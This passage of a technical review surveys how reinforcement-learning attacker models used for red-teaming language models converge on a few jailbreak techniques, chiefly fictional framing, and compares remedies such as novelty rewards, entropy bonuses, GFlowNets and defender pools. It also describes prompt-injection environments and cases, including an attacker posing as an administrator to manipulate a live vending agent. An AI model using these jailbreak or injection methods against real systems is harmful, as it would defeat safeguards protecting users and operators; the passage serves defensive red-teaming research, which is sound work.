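| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| 0.005 | 485 million to 1 | 82 to 1 |

GRPO's odds are far less extreme at small β, but they are still 82 to 1, so only about one attack in 80 would be a translation. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue more generally in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no fixed penalty can prevent concentration once the difference in reward is large enough relative to β.

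### How a small lead grows

These formulas describe where training would end if it ran long enough. Real runs usually stop earlier, so the path matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes. Without a penalty, the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

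p(i) × A(i) − p(j) × A(j)

where A is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, because the learner gets more feedback on outcomes it chooses often.

Suppose an attacker uses fiction 20% of the time and translation 10% of the time, and both always work. The other 70% of its attacks are blunt requests, which never work. The average reward is 0.3, so both techniques have an advantage of 0.7. But fiction's term in the equation is 0.14 and translation's is 0.07, so fiction's share grows faster, which increases its term further. By the time blunt requests have fallen to 1%, fiction accounts for about 92.5% of attacks and translation for 6.5%. The ratio of fiction to translation has gone from 2:1 to about 14:1, although both work equally well. In this simplified setting, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the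 speed of training but not its path, because it scales every outcome's update by the same factor.

An entropy bonus or drift penalty can counteract collapse because it adds its own term to the update. When rewards are equal, for example, the drift penalty pulls the odds back towards their starting value, although a weak penalty may do so too slowly to matter. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or entropy bonus.

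The technique an attacker comes to favor early in training may not be the most effective one. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and makes up 5% of attacks, another works 50% of the time and makes up 25%, and all other attacks fail. Multiplying each technique's share of attacks by the difference between its success rate and the average gives about 0.022 for the first and 0.086 for the second. The less effective technique is reinforced more because the attacker already uses it more often.

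Sampling makes it even harder for a rare technique to catch up. If an attacker uses a technique in 0.5% of its attacks, about 92% of groups of 16 will not contain it. GRPO also penalizes failures heavily once the attacker is doing well, as Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. At a 90% success rate, each success gets an advantage of about 0.33 and each failure about −3. A new technique that works half the time would then get an average advantage of about −1.33, so training would discourage it even though it exposes a real weakness.

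### Measuring the loss of variety

The most detailed measurements of this narrowing come from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a November 2026 study by Chris Tava of Microsoft. Tava trained two models against each other, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with GRPO and a Phi-4-mini defender with DPO. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a drift penalty weight of 0.005. Its instructions did not suggest any techniques. Each of the three runs used a different random seed and lasted 12 rounds, with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender. Each run produced 36,864 training attacks on 96 harmful goals.

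After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals kept out of training. Tava tested these on the original defender, so that changes in the defender would not affect the results. To measure variety, a separate model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances before and after training:

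ADR(u) = [sum over goals b of d_b(u)] / [sum over goals b of d_b(0)]

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between all pairs of valid attacks on goal b after u attacker updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 updates, giving an ADR of 0.60.

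Tava decided in advance to count variety as reduced only if ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker had also become clearly more successful. No run met this test at round 4 or round 8, but all three met it at round 12, using a further sample of attacks:

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | First-attempt success, before training | First-attempt success, round 12 |
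|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

Attack variety rose before it fell. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second, so a researcher who stopped there could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

The narrowing also did not reduce success over repeated tries. The share of goals the attackers broke within eight tries (ASR@8) rose from between 15% and 23% before training to 100% after 24 updates. By contrast, *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on reasoning tasks frequently become more accurate on the first try but less likely to solve a problem within many tries. An attacker may be able to use one good technique on many goals, so a high ASR@8 is weak evidence that it has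 many techniques.

Tava also sorted the successful training attacks into seven kinds, giving each attack the label whose description had the embedding most similar to the attack's. The table pools the three runs and compares each run's first three batches of training attacks with its last three.

| Kind of attack | Share of successes, first three batches | Share of successes, last three batches |
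|---|---|---|
| Fictional or hypothetical framing | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format, such as a translation or summary | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Role play | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Disguised wording or encoding | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claims of authority | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The number of successes that used a change of format roughly tripled between the two periods, from about 290 to about 880, but their share fell because total successes rose from 541 to 5,616. Claims of authority almost disappeared. Since Tava labelled only the successes, the table can't show whether the attackers wrote more fiction or their fiction became more effective.

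### How far the evidence goes

Part of the fall in ADR reflects longer attacks. The average attack grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times its original length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the ADRs at round 12 were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%. The three confidence intervals were still entirely below 1 but extended above 0.75, so no run would have passed the original test on this measure. The correction is also incomplete, because the longest length band has no upper limit and by the end contained nearly all the pairs in two of the runs. The growth of fictional framing is harder to explain by length, since its share rose from 11–16% to 62–70% within each of three length bands.

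The decision to stop may also have made the result look stronger. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that all three runs had confidence intervals below 0.75 at update 22. ADR could change considerably between checkpoints. In the first run, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 in two updates before falling again. The final sample is not an independent check either, because 47% to 74% of its attacks had already appeared at the preceding checkpoint. Still, ADR declined fairly consistently with the number of updates, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 in every run, so the choice of when to stop is unlikely to account for the whole decline.

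All three runs used the same 26 test goals, so their close agreement does not show that the result would hold for other goals. Tava set aside another 380 goals for a final test but never used them.

The study can't show whether training against a changing defender caused the narrowing, because it has no comparison runs with a frozen defender. A changing defender is probably not necessary for narrowing, since Bullwinkel and colleagues saw attackers settle on fiction against a fixed GPT-4.1, and Wallace and colleagues saw attackers narrow when they trained with a single defender. The study also can't separate the mathematical causes of narrowing from judge error, because no human checked the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. If the classifier is more likely to count harmful-sounding fiction as a successful attack, the attackers would have learned to write fiction even if other techniques worked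 just as well.

### Wording, technique and goal

Attacks can vary in wording, technique or goal. An attacker that wants a PIN changes only the wording if it claims to be "someone from IT" instead of "the system administrator". It changes technique if it asks for a translation of the developer's message instead, and it changes goal if it tries to make the defender delete a file. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) built a similar distinction into training by generating varied goals first and then training an attacker to pursue them.

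Tava's study did not measure how varied the goals were, because the training program supplied the goals. The clearest evidence that wording became less varied is the share of near-duplicates among attacks on the same goal, which rose from at most 4.5% before training to between 13% and 21% afterwards. The seven labels measure technique only roughly, because they were assigned by automatically comparing attacks with short descriptions, and there were no human labels to check them against. An attack that combines several techniques also gets only one label.

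ADR doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in technique. Suppose the eight attacks on a goal are four identical copies of a fictional request and four identical copies of a translation request, and the two texts are 0.25 apart. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 combine a fictional request with a translation request, so the average distance is 16 × 0.25 / 28, or about 0.143. Eight rewordings of one fictional request, each 0.143 from the others, would get the same score with only one technique. The first and third runs both ended with an average distance of 0.143, but fictional framing accounted for 79% of successes in the first run's last batch and 32% in the third's.

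## Methods for keeping attacks varied

If an attacker model gets as much reward for its thousandth request framed as fiction as for its first, training does not push it to try other methods, such as translating the request into another language. Developers can encourage variety by changing the reward, the way the attacker searches or the models it attacks. Each of these changes keeps attacks varied in some way, but often only in their wording.

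### Rewards for novelty

A novelty reward gives the attacker model a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. In 2024, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* used this reward to train an attacker, comparing each new attack with a store of past ones.

With such a bonus, a technique earns less the more the attacker uses it. Suppose again that fiction works 60% of the time and translation 50%, and that each attack also earns λ times the share of recent attacks that used a different technique. If fiction's share is x, the average rewards are:

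fiction: 0.6 + λ(1 − x)

translation: 0.5 + λx

Training shifts the attacker towards whichever technique earns more reward, so it settles where the two rewards are equal, at x = 0.5 + 0.05/λ. With λ at 0.5, the attacker uses fiction 60% of the time. With λ at 0.1 or less, it still uses only fiction. With λ above 1.1, the attacker also starts writing blunt requests that never work, because their novelty alone earns enough reward. The right value of λ therefore depends on the gap between the techniques' success rates, which the developer doesn't know before training.

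Beutel and colleagues set the attacker's goal in advance and added a bonus for attacks that differ in style from its past attempts. Because the goal is fixed, the attacker can't earn the bonus by switching to another harmful topic.

Methods like these usually measure how much attacks differ by the distance between their words or embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, point out that superficial edits can increase such distances. Their evidence comes from RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues also trained with several diversity rewards. The table shows how similar each trained attacker's outputs were to one another, so lower scores mean more variety. BLEU measures shared word sequences.

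| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini's rating | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every reward improved the score it targeted, with almost no drop in attack success. When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the attacker trained with the BLEU reward had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one trained with the embedding reward opened each attack with a different irrelevant question, then made the same request in the same way.

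In the worked example, the bonus made translation worthwhile because changing technique was the only way to earn it. If a random question earns the same bonus, the attacker can keep using fiction, with its 60% success rate, and still get the bonus.

A second measure sometimes reveals that an attacker has lowered its similarity score without varying its attacks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded low BLEU, for example, embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. But when they rewarded low embedding similarity, GPT-4o-mini, which had played no part in training, rated the attacks' similarity at only 0.01, although they all used the same underlying strategy. Good scores on several measures are therefore weak evidence of variety unless someone also reads the attacks.

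Wen and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds converged on different strategies, such as a polite tone in one run and a commanding tone in another. This source of variety needs no score. Using several runs can cover more than one strategy, but each run requires a full round of training, and two runs may still converge on the same strategy.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus, which rewards an attacker for spreading probability over more possible next tokens, helped PISmith's attacker succeed against a strong defender. But the bonus doesn't ensure that an attacker keeps using several techniques, because entropy can be high within a single technique. An attacker that uses only fiction but chooses evenly among four words for the kind of novel has an entropy of ln 4 (about 1.39) at that point in the text, while one that chooses evenly between fiction and translation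 has an entropy of only ln 2 (about 0.69).

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two token-level remedies. The first was a bonus modelled on PISmith's, which they applied only to an attack's first five tokens, where the attacker tends to commit to a strategy, and only when average entropy fell below 2. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the increases and decreases cancel out.

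They trained three Qwen2.5-14B attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, differing only in the remedy, and had each write eight attacks on every test goal:

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

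The attacker trained with OPEFO kept the same dominant strategy as the attacker trained with no remedy, presenting almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The OPEFO attacker's token entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.17 during training, so a developer who monitored only entropy would have seen no sign of a problem.

With the entropy bonus, the attacks also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants as framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider most of this variation superficial because each version still put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The bonus also lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points and was hard to tune. At a maximum strength of 0.1 it kept entropy steady, but at 0.15 it outweighed the main reward and the attacks became incoherent.

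Each remedy was tested in only one training run, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The sampled attacks are stronger evidence, and they are consistent with Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation that the reward favours whichever framing works reliably and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding another.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a training method from 2021, change what counts as the best attacker. Instead of maximising its average reward, the attacker learns to write each attack y with a probability proportional to that attack's reward R(y):

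p(y) = R(y) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If the only possible attacks were a fictional request with a reward of 0.6 and a translation with a reward of 0.5, Z would be 1.1. The attacker would write the fictional request about 55% of the time and the translation about 45%, in proportion to their rewards. An attacker that maximised its average reward would write only the fictional request.

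Rearranging the formula gives the trajectory balance condition, Z × p(y) = R(y). The trajectory is the sequence of tokens that makes up the attack, and p(y) is the product of their probabilities. Training reduces the squared gap between the logarithms of the two sides:

loss = [ln Z + ln p(y) − ln R(y)]²

Suppose the attacker writes the fictional request 90% of the time and the translation request 10% of the time. The gap inside the brackets is ln(1.1 × 0.9 / 0.6) = 0.50 for fiction and ln(1.1 × 0.1 / 0.5) = −1.51 for translation. Training therefore makes fiction less likely and translation more likely until both gaps are zero.

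Variety still depends on how the designer scales the reward. Some versions raise the reward to an adjustable power, which can make the attacks concentrate again. The tenth power, for example, raises the odds of fiction over translation from 1.2:1 to about 6:1.

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the training program has to estimate Z while it trains the attacker. If the estimate were 2.2 instead of 1.1, both gaps would be ln 2 even if the attacker's probabilities were already correct, and training would wrongly push both probabilities down.

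The proportional rule applies to individual texts, not to techniques, so a technique with many possible texts can dominate. If 1,000 different fictional requests each had a reward of 0.6 and 100 translations each had a reward of 0.5, fiction would make up 92% of attacks. Even small, undeserved rewards can crowd out good attacks if enough texts receive them. A million meaningless strings with a reward of 0.2 each would outweigh 1,000 excellent attacks with a reward of 0.9 each by about 222 to 1.

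### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, tackle both the estimate of Z and the undeserved rewards. Their method removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

loss = [ln(p(y₁) / p(y₂)) − ln(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

For an attacker that writes the fictional request 90% of the time, this loss is (ln 9 − ln 1.2)², or about 4.06. The loss falls to zero when the odds of writing that request reach 1.2 to 1, and its formula does not include Z.

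Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same optimum as the old one. Averaged over pairs of attacks, the loss equals twice the variance of ln p(y) − ln R(y). It is lowest when that variance is zero, which means that p(y) is the same constant times R(y) for every attack. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the constant is 1/Z. The proof assumes that every possible text has a positive reward and probability.

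Rewards are also noisy, because the defender's replies vary and the classifier can score similar replies differently. Stable-GFlowNet therefore ignores pairs whose rewards are close. Training might then never compare fiction and translation directly, but it can still compare each with a weak attack. If fiction must be six times as likely as an attack with a reward of 0.1, and translation must be five times as likely as that same attack, then fiction must be 1.2 times as likely as translation.

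Finally, the method filters out gibberish, which classifiers often score at about 0.2 to 0.3, according to Kwon and colleagues. It averages the log-probabilities that a reference model assigns to an attack's least likely tokens, and sets the reward to zero if the average is too low. Earlier GFlowNet attackers commonly multiplied the reward by the reference model's probability for the whole text, which keeps the attacker close to that model.

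The filter made more difference than the new loss. The table shows how many distinct successful attacks each combination found:

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score only | 0 | 0 |
| Score × reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score with the new filter | 67 | 108 |

Ignoring close pairs raised the last figure to 121. Encoded text also contains unlikely tokens, so an attacker trained with the filter may learn to avoid encodings that work. These counts can't show whether this happens.

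For the main comparison, Kwon and colleagues had each method write 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 scored five replies to each attack, and an attack succeeded if the average score was above 0.5. They then grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the groups:

| Method | Success rate | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
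| PPO with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The curiosity reward cost PPO 55 percentage points of success and added one group, which is within the variation between runs.

The number of groups depends on how often a method succeeds as well as on how varied its attacks are. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with GRPO against other models, succeeded only about 75 times, so nearly every success formed its own group. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded roughly 950 times and formed one group for every seven successes. It found more kinds of attack within a fixed number of attempts, but its successes were less distinct from one another.

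The 134 groups probably don't represent 134 different techniques. The attackers received one fixed instruction and no specific goals, so two groups may apply the same technique to different harmful subjects.

A further test gives better evidence that the variety is real. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the defender to refuse each method's attacks. Against the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.03% in the opposite direction. Stable-GFlowNet had evidently found weaknesses that the ordinary version had missed.

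In a smaller study, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a GFlowNet attacker against Gemma 3 4B, then had it imitate its own best attacks. Success rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The study adds little on the question of variety, because the starting point was a model that had only learned from examples. It can't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced less varied attacks. Using Llama Guard as the classifier led to less varied attacks than using Qwen3Guard in Turkish, but more varied ones in English.

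### Archives and lists of techniques

Another approach organises the search for attacks without changing the attacker's weights. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, keeps an archive of attacks in a grid, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It repeatedly selects an attack and has a language model rewrite it, to try to fill every cell. Attacks compete only with others in the same cell, so a fictional request about weapons can't displace a translated request, however well it works. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for a good attack of every kind.

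The grid guarantees variety only along its two dimensions. Kwon and colleagues argue that attacks confined to the grid work poorly against a defender trained on similar topics or styles. They also say that strong attacks are often hard to find with such methods, because the model that writes the attacks never learns from its successes.

AUTOPI applies a similar idea to prompt injection, using a list from PIATLAS, a published taxonomy of 34 techniques divided into 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, an untrained attacker model writes one injection per sub-technique, then uses a judge's feedback to revise those that fail. A user can also skip the list and have AUTOPI refine a single existing injection.

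Damianakis and Psounis compared these two strategies on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the defender and the same budget of 529 attempts per scenario:

| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, first 100 attempts | Techniques with a success, all 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine one strong injection | 67.0% | 20 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Work through the list | 42.9% | 24 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

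Refining one injection broke far more scenarios than working through the list, but only working through the list kept finding new techniques after the first 100 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A search that only built on earlier successes had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% versus 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81).

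Developers can combine AUTOPI's two strategies. Together, they broke 70.6% of the scenarios, only slightly more than refinement alone, so the main benefit of also working through the list was the extra techniques.

### Training against several defenders

A varied set of defenders can also make a single technique insufficient. Suppose fiction works against one defender 60% of the time and translation 10%, while the rates are reversed for another. An attacker that always uses fiction succeeds 35% of the time on average across the two, compared with 60% for one that chooses the better technique for each defender.

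This incentive exists only if the attacker can distinguish between the defenders. If it can't, every mixture of the two techniques succeeds 35% of the time on average, so using only one works just as well. The incentive also disappears if a third technique works 70% of the time against both defenders, because the attacker can then use that technique alone.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a pool of defenders after attackers trained against just one had collapsed onto a few strategies. GPT-Red can tell the defenders apart by testing draft attacks on them. Wallace and colleagues found that the pool encouraged more tailored attacks, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack.

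Researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. Many successful attacks did not transfer well, so GPT-Red had evidently tailored its attacks to each defender instead of relying on one that worked everywhere.

The experiment doesn't show that having more defenders prevented the collapse, because the collapse occurred in co-training with one defender, whereas the nine defenders had fixed weights. It also doesn't show that the attacks on each defender were varied, since an attacker could use a single technique against each of the nine and still produce a varied set overall. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attacks differ greatly even within a single environment, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measurement.

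Training against more defenders doesn't always make attacks more varied. RL-Hammer's joint training gives the highest reward to attacks that work on both defenders. This favours universal attacks, which GPT-Red's pool of defenders discourages.

### Rewarding new techniques

The most direct way to keep attacks varied is to give the attacker an extra reward for a new technique but not for a new wording. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind does this in its system for red-teaming Gemini 4. They say the system is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, because a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked.

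They also cite a result from the report that shows how much an unrestricted search can miss. An adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of one set of tool-use scenarios within 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to turn injection, which disguises an instruction by imitating the structure of a conversation, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

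How well a technique reward works depends on how much repeated successes earn. Suppose a technique's first success earns 1 and every later success earns 0.5. Once fiction has succeeded, it averages 0.3 per attack, so translation, at 0.5, becomes more attractive. But a third technique that works 10% of the time averages only 0.1, so the attacker would still ignore it. If repeated successes earned nothing, even that technique would be worth trying, but the attacker would then rarely earn a reward, and most groups of attacks would give GRPO nothing to learn from.

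The reward also needs a judge that can tell a new technique from a new wording. Adding capital letters or irrelevant questions to an attack doesn't change its technique, so it shouldn't earn any reward for variety. But in RL-Hammer's experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave such attacks high variety scores. A judge with a fixed list of techniques has a clearer task, although it can still mislabel attacks. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google has published neither its division of attacks into strategies nor any coverage figures, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess how well the reward works.

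### Cost and dependence on a list

Methods that work from a list take little compute to start because they need no training. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that AUTOPI uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. The trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* uses about 1.8, or at least 4.7 when its training compute is spread over the attempts in their experiments. They estimated the training at roughly 78 GPU-hours on their own hardware by extrapolating from one of its three stages. The compute per attempt would fall if the attacker were used more widely. The trained attacker was also stronger in one comparison with a generous budget, where it broke 87.4% of AgentDojo scenarios and AUTOPI's refinement strategy broke 68.2%.

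Trained methods are also more likely to fail in a given run. A slightly stronger entropy bonus made attacks incoherent, and GFlowNets trained on the classifier's score alone found no successful attacks. Even Stable-GFlowNet's results vary. When Kwon and colleagues tried its attacks on Llama 3.2 3B, which it had not trained against, the average success rate was 15%, with a spread across three trials larger than that average. Comparing attacks in pairs adds little computation, since running the models once per attack still takes the most.

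AUTOPI works from a list of techniques, so even with more computing power it can't deliberately look for one that the list leaves out, though the list can grow as researchers catalogue new techniques. GFlowNets and pools of defenders aren't limited to a list, but they don't guarantee that the attacker will try any particular technique.

Developers could give a trained attacker a technique from a list and reward it for making that technique work. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a similar method, training an attacker with several different instructions, but have not tested it. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red already responds well to examples and general guidance on strategy, so a developer could direct it towards techniques it would otherwise underuse.

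## How training environments limit what an attacker finds

Rewards for variety work only within the scenarios in which an attacker trains. If an attacker can only write chat messages during training, no reward can teach it to hide an instruction in a web page. Researchers call these scenarios environments. Each one determines what the defender is doing, what the attacker is trying to achieve and what the attacker may change.

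### Seven choices in an environment

The designer of an environment makes at least seven choices:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attack goal | Steal a password, delete a folder, get help with a weapon |
| Defender's task | Answer a question, sort email, fix a bug |
| Place of insertion | User's message, email body, web page, file |
| Medium | Text, image |
| Number of turns | One message, a conversation |
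| Knowledge of the defender | None, the user's last message, results of trial attacks |
| Defender | One small open model, a pool of recent models |

AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use, contains 520 goals. Suppose a study tries all of them in single chat messages, as text, without trial attacks, against one defender. Even a coarse list of alternatives might have four kinds of task, three places of insertion, two media, two options for turns (one or several), two levels of knowledge and five defenders. The number of combinations is then

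520 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 249,600

The study covers 520 of these combinations, or about 0.2%. Some are impossible, since a plain chat has no web page to edit, but even if half were, the share would be only 0.4%. Repeating the original 520 goals with images would double the share, while adding another 520 goals would leave it unchanged because the total number of combinations would double too.

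Training on a small share of the combinations matters less if skills carry over from one combination to another. An attacker that learns to exploit fictional framing in chat may also be able to use it in an email. Researchers can only find out by testing the attacker on scenarios it did not train on.

An attacker trained without the chance to try attacks before submitting one would have no reason to learn two methods that Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red using. In one task with a secret PIN, GPT-Red used its trial attacks to narrow down the possible numbers until it had the PIN. In another, it wrote a script that ran five variants of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time.

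### How OpenAI turns ordinary tasks into attack environments

Writing thousands of realistic scenarios by hand would be slow, so OpenAI builds environments for GPT-Red from the large collections of ordinary tasks it already uses to train its models' abilities.

Suppose the defender has to make slides from a set of market reports. When the defender is about to read one of the reports, the training program pauses it, lets GPT-Red edit the file, and then lets the defender continue. The original task supplies realistic files and tools, and a way to tell whether the defender finished the user's work. The designer has to add a goal for the attacker and a check for whether the attack succeeded. Typical goals are sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

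For text injections, OpenAI converted four groups of tasks. In browsing tasks, GPT-Red edits the text of one website. In tasks that use connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, it edits an email body or a calendar description. In tasks that use functions an outside developer might define, it replaces the output of one function call. In coding tasks, it edits selected local files or a tool's response.

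In separate environments for image attacks, GPT-Red uses an image generator and must submit only an image. It may alter a limited region, such as a banner advertisement, of a web page that the defender sees as a screenshot, or add an image to search results. If it replaces a document, the new image must keep the facts that the defender needs for the user's task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt that included an address for sending stolen data.

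The chat environments are simpler. For direct injection, GPT-Red writes one message that ranks below the developer's or system's instructions. For jailbreaks, it steers a conversation towards help the model is forbidden to give, for instance by moving from debugging software to writing malware.

This method lets the attack environments expand with the defender's abilities, because when OpenAI starts training its models on a new kind of work, it can convert those tasks too. But any gaps in the training tasks carry over to the attack environments. If customers use an agent for work that the training tasks don't resemble, GPT-Red gets no practice attacking it there.

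### What GPT-Red may not do

To stop GPT-Red from cheating, its rules let each attack on an agent change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. These rules exclude some attacks that a real adversary could make. For example, an adversary could send two emails, one citing an invented company policy and the other appearing to confirm it. If the agent opens them separately, GPT-Red could write only one. An adversary could also publish a code repository with an AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for a coding agent. An agent might treat those instructions as its user's, but GPT-Red is not allowed to edit such files.

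The training program also sets the attack's goal and insertion point. GPT-Red therefore gets a lot of practice writing emails that hijack an agent, but little practice deciding whether an email, a calendar entry or a web page would work best.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks, and that they plan to broaden its training in all three. Their main tests outside the training scenarios concern prompt injection, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-Red would do at jailbreaking.

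### GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios

The largest of these tests used scenarios from the 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red.

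The gap between GPT-Red and people as a group is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. The GPT-Red paper reports the comparison as average success rates, so the 13% probably reflects how often a typical human attack worked. In the original competition, people together broke 35% of scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, although only 0.5% of their attempts on it succeeded. People together therefore probably broke GPT-5.1 in well over 13% of scenarios.

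Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, gives a better idea of what the training added. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try drafts on the defender, but GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to run more trials than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often after the same number, so training had evidently improved its use of each trial as well as its persistence.

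GPT-5.1 was already an old model at the time of this test, so it was easier to attack than the strongest defenders in GPT-Red's training. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the training run on GPT versions excluded from that run, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Attacking older models from the same company is a fairly easy test of transfer. A newer model, or one from another developer, might have different weaknesses.

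A second test targeted Vendy, a live AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulation of it. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live system, using invented message data to pose as a trusted administrator.

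GPT-Red had never trained on this business, so the result is good evidence that its skills extend beyond its training tasks. It is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do, because the simulation closely matched the real system. An outsider without such a simulation would have to experiment on the live agent, where failed attempts might alert its operators.

In the third test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which of ten tasks to work on next and apply what it had learned from earlier attempts. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times, but ten tasks are too few to show precisely where GPT-Red's advantage begins.

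### Unfamiliar goals and a different scorer

OpenAI's tests changed the scenario but mostly kept familiar kinds of goal, such as stealing data. Researchers at NVIDIA tested new goals more directly in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published in April 2026. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals that had no good judge during training.

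Their goals came from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses and includes programs, called detectors, that recognise each kind of failure. The researchers divided the goals into a training set and an unseen set. For each goal, a large Qwen model wrote specific examples and suggested ways to disguise a request. Combining the examples with the disguises produced 36,220 instructions for training the attacker, a much smaller Qwen3-8B. During training, a language model judged success using a written rubric. Garak's detectors scored the attacks on the unseen goals.

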